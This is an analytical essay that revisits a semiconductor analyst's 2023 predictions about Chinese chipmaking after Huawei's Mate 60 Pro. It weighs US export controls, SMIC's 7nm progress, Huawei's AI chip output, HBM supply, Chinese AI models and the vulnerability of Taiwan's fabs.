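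Metrology and inspection may be nearly as hard. Fuller found that Chinese suppliers had made little progress beyond simple jobs such as checking wafers before production starts. KLA improves its machines with data from the world's most advanced fabs, and a Chinese newcomer cannot easily get that data.

The House Select Committee on the CCP makes a better version of Maire's argument. As long as foreign companies supply most of a fab's equipment, Chinese toolmakers can replace it one machine at a time and learn from a factory running at high volume. A general ban would force them to replace every type of tool at once, with fewer working fabs to learn in. On this view, the other controls matter mainly in case China produces a usable immersion scanner.

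### November 2023: the "Chipocalypse"

By November Maire was less worried about 7nm than about how much equipment China was buying. Maire (2023) wrote in *The Coming China Chipocalypse*, which SemiWiki published on 15 November, that China had accounted for 48% of Lam's business, 46% of ASML's and 43% of KLA's in the latest quarter. He expected this equipment to produce a flood of cheap chips. He thought memory would suffer most because buyers hardly care who made it, and that the American memory maker Micron was therefore in particular danger, along with GlobalFoundries. He expected the toolmakers to do well for a while and then lose business as China learned to make its own machines.

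He blamed the sanctions, which he said had "exactly the opposite effect of the intentions". The prospect of further restrictions had "scared" China into buying far more than it needed. His call in September for wider sanctions can be reconciled with this view, because a government that restricts a little and hints at more gives its target both a reason to stockpile and the time to do it, while a sudden and complete ban would not.

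Others in the industry also saw stockpiling. CSIS notes that in July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International both expected Chinese purchases to fall because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. It adds that many tools had probably not been installed yet. But CSIS doubts that sanctions caused the expansion, because China was likely to build many fabs anyway.

Maire's percentages were also high partly because demand elsewhere was weak. According to SemiWiki, Lam's revenue was $3.48 billion in the quarter when China's share was 48%, so its sales there were about $1.7 billion. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) reports that China's share was only 35% in the quarter that ended in September 2026, but sales there were $2.89 billion. Lam was selling about 70% more to China than when Maire gave his warning, even though it said that licensing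 rules had reduced its revenue.

### Did the wider controls arrive?

Maire had expected sanctions to reach well beyond ASML. Some tightening was very likely, because Commerce Secretary Raimondo had told Congress the day before his September note that new rules would address the SMIC chip. The rules came out on 17 October and affected ASML most, although Maire had said that restricting ASML alone was not enough. Besides setting a new overlay limit, the United States claimed authority over foreign scanners with any American content, where the threshold had previously been 25%.

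Fuller thought the October 2023 rules were in some ways looser for other tools. Officials narrowed the technical definitions and, to match Japan, replaced "capable of" with "designed for" in describing controlled equipment. One of Fuller's industry sources called the result a "hot mess". A tool that worked well at 7nm might escape the controls if its maker had not designed it for 7nm.

The December 2024 rules were much closer to Maire's forecast. Toolmakers had been supplying some blacklisted fabs through overseas subsidiaries, and McGuire says the Biden administration acted to stop this. The new rules covered foreign-made tools containing even one chip made with American technology, which is practically all of them. Commerce also blacklisted several more fabs. American companies' sales to restricted Chinese fabs slowed over the next three months.

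But the rules exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Those two governments now bar roughly the same tools from all of China as the United States does, but they still allow some sales to advanced fabs and most servicing. The effect was already visible in 2024, when Applied Materials, KLA and Lam sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies then under American restrictions, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Tokyo Electron sold those companies $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. Maire was therefore proved right about the three American toolmakers about 15 months after he wrote, but he was only partly right about the foreign suppliers.

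Blacklists also miss companies that have not yet been listed. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on a restricted list fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that the government restricted only later rose by about $2 billion. The committee suspects that the second group replaced the first, though it does not accuse Lam of breaking the law. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* also describes evasion through new Chinese companies.

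In late 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to align their controls with America's. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) says the bill targets immersion scanners and support for machines already in China. 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026) says its backers want to attach it to the annual defence bill before the year-end recess, and cites a JPMorgan estimate that it could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. The Dutch government and the European Commission object. The Commerce Department's latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns AI chips and the data centres that rent them out, not chipmaking tools. No government has adopted the 200mm limit.

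### Do controls help Chinese toolmakers?

McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, argues that chipmaking equipment gives the United States its strongest leverage over China's technology. Equipment makes up 70% to 80% of the cost of an advanced fab, and China finds it unusually hard to copy. He would bar all 300mm tools and apply American rules to companies in allied countries until their governments adopt equivalent ones. He also wants to end foreign servicing, because he thinks China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML's help.

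ASML argues the opposite, that a forced cutoff would speed up China's own toolmaking, as 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports. The company has an interest in saying so, since about a fifth of its sales this year are in China, but the argument does not depend on its motives. A Chinese fab that can buy from Lam has little reason to risk its yield on an unproven local machine. Once it cannot buy from Lam, the local toolmaker gains a customer and the chance to improve.

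The most careful reply comes from CSIS, which notes that China set targets for replacing foreign chipmaking tools in 2015, before the modern controls, and came to dominate solar cell equipment without American restrictions to spur it on. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew quickly both before and after the controls. But CSIS also reports that the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant controls applied to it. YMTC was reacting to Washington's treatment of the telecoms firm ZTE the year before. Controls, or the fear of them, clearly made Chinese firms more eager to switch away from American technology.

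The November 2024 CSIS study put Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in China at 9.6% in 2023, or 15% on another estimate. Tom's Hardware cites figures from China's semiconductor industry association that put it at 35% in 2025. TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026) puts it at 20% to 30%, up from about 10% three years earlier. On either figure, substitution accelerated while the controls were tightening. That does not prove the controls caused it, since Beijing was also spending heavily on the industry, but it makes ASML's argument harder to dismiss than it was in 2024.

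But governments have restricted lithography longest, and Chinese companies have replaced the least of it, which suggests that how hard a machine is to build matters more than the incentive to copy it. The risk of encouraging substitutes is greatest for deposition and etch, the tools Maire most wanted to add to the controls. When he proposed that in 2023, Chinese suppliers were still small, and a ban would have left many fabs without a replacement. By February 2025, Maire (2025) suspected that Applied Materials was losing sales in China to competitors as well as to export rules. That October, in a note on the SEMICON West trade show, he wrote that Congress had woken up to the problem "long after cows are gone".

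## Had the United States already lost, and would Taiwan become a liability?

Maire argued that if the goal was to keep China out of 5G and AI, the United States had lost the chip war "by definition". He estimated that if SMIC could make 7nm chips in 2023, it was about five years behind TSMC and perhaps a couple of years behind Intel and Samsung. That was close enough for 5G, and a 5nm process would take China "firmly into AI applications".

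His estimate of the gap was common. Patel and colleagues also put SMIC a handful of years behind TSMC at worst. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* put the gap at four to five years, because TSMC had fully scaled up its 7nm production by 2019. These figures measure how long ago TSMC reached the same point, not how long SMIC will need to reach TSMC's current position. SMIC has slowed down, and at 5nm the gap is likely to be about eight years. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

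Maire overestimated how advanced a process AI chips require. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, on its 7nm process, so SMIC did not need 5nm to make a useful AI chip. But his conclusion also depends on what the United States was trying to do.

### What was the goal?

A single good chip can defeat a policy of keeping China out of a technology altogether. Washington had tried something close to this with Huawei and SMIC. According to Gregory Allen's study for CSIS, the Trump administration's controls explicitly sought to stop the two companies from making 5G chips or any chips more advanced than 10nm. The Mate 60 Pro showed that this had failed. Huawei had sold 240 million phones in 2019 and forecast sales of only 30 million for 2023, but it raised that forecast to about 40 million with the new phone. The controls had never shut China as a whole out of 5G, since TSMC could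 still make chips for companies such as Xiaomi and Oppo.

The October 2022 rules had a different stated aim. In a passage that Patel and colleagues quote, the government said the rules were meant "to limit the PRC's ability to obtain advanced computing chips" and its ability to develop AI for uses that threatened American security. The month before, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had described the policy as keeping "as large of a lead as possible". Both aims are matters of degree, so judging the policy requires estimates of how much China can make and how much more it would have made without the controls, and the phone could not provide either.

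### What others concluded in 2023

Patel and colleagues came closest to Maire's view. Eight days before his note, they wrote that the controls were failing, and they made a broader case than he did. Nvidia had designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that stayed within the rules by communicating more slowly with other chips, and Chinese companies had bought hundreds of thousands of them. Patel and colleagues expected China to own more than a million Nvidia chips of at least A100 quality by the end of 2024, and Chinese firms to be able to make A100-class chips at SMIC in significant volumes within two years.

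Allen called the phone chip a legitimate breakthrough in his CSIS study, but he thought people were concluding too much from it. SMIC's progress proved that the controls were not having all their intended effects, but not that they were strategically useless, and Japan and the Netherlands had only just joined them. He still thought the allied restrictions had come too late to stop SMIC from building a plant that could soon process 35,000 7nm wafers a month, and he worried about what the Chinese military would do with the AI chips.

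Commerce Secretary Raimondo told Congress on 19 September that there was "no evidence" that China could make 7nm chips at scale. The shorter CSIS commentary largely agreed, noting that yields could be as low as 15%. Two weeks later, Raimondo told senators that the reports were "incredibly disturbing" and that "we need different tools" (Lim, 2023, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone*).

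Her first statement was already doubtful for phones. Industry sources told Allen's team at CSIS that SMIC was using about a third of a 35,000-wafer monthly capacity for 7nm, with a yield of roughly 50%. At 550 chips per wafer, that comes to about 3.2 million working chips a month, or 38 million a year. McGuire said in ChinaTalk's 2025 interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei was making more than 50 million smartphone chips a year.

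### From phone chips to AI chips

AI chips are harder to make in quantity because they are larger. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, compared with 107 for the phone chip. In the simple defect model, a 50% yield on the phone chip implies about 0.65 defects per square centimetre. About 1% of the larger dies would have no defects at that rate, compared with 39% at the rate of 0.14 that Patel and colleagues reported in 2023. Designers can save some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, but a process good enough for phones may still be very wasteful for AI chips. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei reduced the dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, to about 400 square millimetres.

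At first Huawei avoided much of the problem by obtaining dies from TSMC. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, report that it received more than 2.9 million of them, in violation of the export controls. They put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, most of them 910Cs. Those chips would have needed a little over two million dies, so the TSMC supply could have covered all of them, even with some losses in assembly. SMIC made Ascend dies too, but Huawei's AI chip sales in those years are weak evidence of how well SMIC was doing.

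Estimates of total output also differ. The Commerce Department said in 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire found this credible, partly because a press report that Huawei would double its output to 600,000 in 2026 implied about 300,000 in 2025.

By 2025, the supply of memory limited Chinese AI chip production more than SMIC's capacity did. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data quickly. Chinese companies had obtained about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied seven million of them in the month between December 2024, when the United States announced HBM controls, and the compliance deadline. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, but expected it to make about 300,000 without more foreign supplies.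 They had clearly changed their view since 2023, and now judged that export controls had been "effective in constraining and limiting Chinese chip production".

Huawei has done better than that forecast by designing a version of the Ascend 950 that uses slower memory. Epoch AI estimates its 2026 production as follows:

| 2026 estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
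| Combined computing power, in equivalents of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power. Half of its chips use the slower memory. Another 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to remain about four years behind in both chip performance and total computing power until 2030.

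These figures cover only two companies' production, so they don't measure how much computing power is available in each country. Nvidia sells around the world, and China has other chip designers. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that Huawei and its rival Cambricon are set to dominate chip sales for Chinese AI servers as Nvidia retreats. The comparison also leaves out software, which makes Huawei's chips less useful in practice, and memory speed, where the gap is smaller. These omissions don't come close to accounting for a 25-fold difference. If the aim was to limit how much AI hardware China could make, the United States had not lost in 2023 and has not lost since.

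### How good are Chinese AI models?

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world for model intelligence in July. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

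Other estimates vary with the method. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the lag may grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

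China is firmly in AI, as Maire said it would be, but it did not get there through SMIC's 5nm process. Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. A strong Chinese model is therefore poor evidence of what SMIC can make, though it does suggest that holding back SMIC alone could not have kept China out of AI.

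### From "hollow victory" to liability

Maire's argument about Taiwan starts from the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chip factories protects the island from attack. He had earlier believed that China would gain little by seizing them. He wrote that someone could destroy the EUV scanners with a grenade on the way out, leaving China with useless fabs and a "hollow victory". In his February 2023 note on SemiWiki, he also argued that the fabs would soon stop working without support from foreign equipment makers.

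In September he thought the Mate 60 Pro might have reversed this logic, and asked who needed Taiwan more. China now had its own 7nm process and would probably have 5nm before long, while the United States had no domestic foundry that could make advanced AI or 5G chips. China could therefore fire a few small missiles at TSMC's fabs and do far more harm to the United States than to itself, because China was "essentially cut off from TSMC anyway". Once the fabs were gone, he argued, Washington would have no semiconductors left to protect, and Taiwan would become a liability.

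This was less of a reversal than he suggested. In February he had warned that China might put "one very small missile into each fab" to deprive everyone else of chips. By September he had also come to believe that China could manage without them.

### Would China lose less?

Huawei could not legally order its chips from TSMC, but most of China still had access to chips made there. TSMC makes phone chips for Xiaomi and Oppo, as well as the Nvidia chips that Chinese AI developers prefer. Even Huawei has depended on TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei used shell companies to have it make networking chips and a 5nm server processor, in addition to the Ascend dies. Orders placed with TSMC free SMIC's capacity for AI chips. If TSMC's fabs stopped, SMIC would have to choose between making AI chips and phone chips for the whole country.

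But Maire was arguing about relative losses, and his case there is stronger. McGuire told ChinaTalk that America's AI chips come largely from factories in Taiwan. By the 2026 estimates, a halt in production there would threaten most of Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents, while Huawei could keep making many of its 880,000. China would have far fewer chips than it wanted, but its share of the world's new computing power would rise sharply. It is a separate question whether Beijing would accept the damage to its own economy for that advantage, or bomb the most valuable factories on an island it claims as its own.

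Maire expected readers to object that the world would still have Samsung. He replied that its fabs were "just about in artillery or short rocket range" of North Korea, which he called China's puppet. Samsung's main South Korean fabs are south of Seoul, within reach of North Korean rockets, but this gives China much less leverage than Maire implied. China needs South Korea's chips too. Samsung alone supplied 11.4 million of China's foreign HBM stacks, and the memory in the Mate 60 Pro came from another South Korean company, SK Hynix. An attack would also hit a country that the United States has a treaty obligation to defend and where it keeps troops.

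### Would Washington still defend Taiwan?

Maire's last step depends on his claim that the US government "likely doesn't care about the Taiwanese people", only about the strategic value of chips. He offered no evidence for this, and the history is against it. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded. The act commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive arms and to maintain the capacity to resist force against it, though it does not require the United States to fight. In 1996, when Taiwan did not yet lead in advanced chips, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area after Chinese missile tests. Taiwan's position between Japan and the Philippines also matters to American military planners, and its fate would affect how far other allies trust American promises. Losing the fabs would remove one reason to defend the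 island, but these other reasons would remain.

Washington would lose its interest in the fabs only after China had destroyed them. Until then, the more the United States needs them, the more reason it has to deter an attack. Maire's argument is therefore stronger as a warning that the shield could fail once a war had begun than as a reason for the United States to treat Taiwan as a burden beforehand.

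### A decade or two to independence

Maire thought the United States was "likely a decade or two and more away" from independence in semiconductors, even if it tripled the size of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. He mocked Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, for believing it could happen by 2028. At the time, TSMC had delayed its Arizona plant, and the government had not decided who would receive the subsidies.

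Maire's statement that no American fab could make an AI chip for an outside customer was out of date within about two years, sooner than his tone suggested. TSMC began making 4nm-class chips in volume in Arizona in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer of its Blackwell AI chips made there. Intel also began producing chips on its 18A process in Arizona in 2025.

Independence is a much higher standard. TSMC still had most of its advanced capacity in Taiwan, and the first Blackwell wafers made in Arizona had to go there for final assembly with their memory. American AI chips also need HBM, much of it from South Korea, and making them requires EUV scanners from the Netherlands. If Taiwan's fabs were lost, the Arizona plants would reduce the damage but not come close to replacing them, so Maire's estimate of a decade or two remains plausible.
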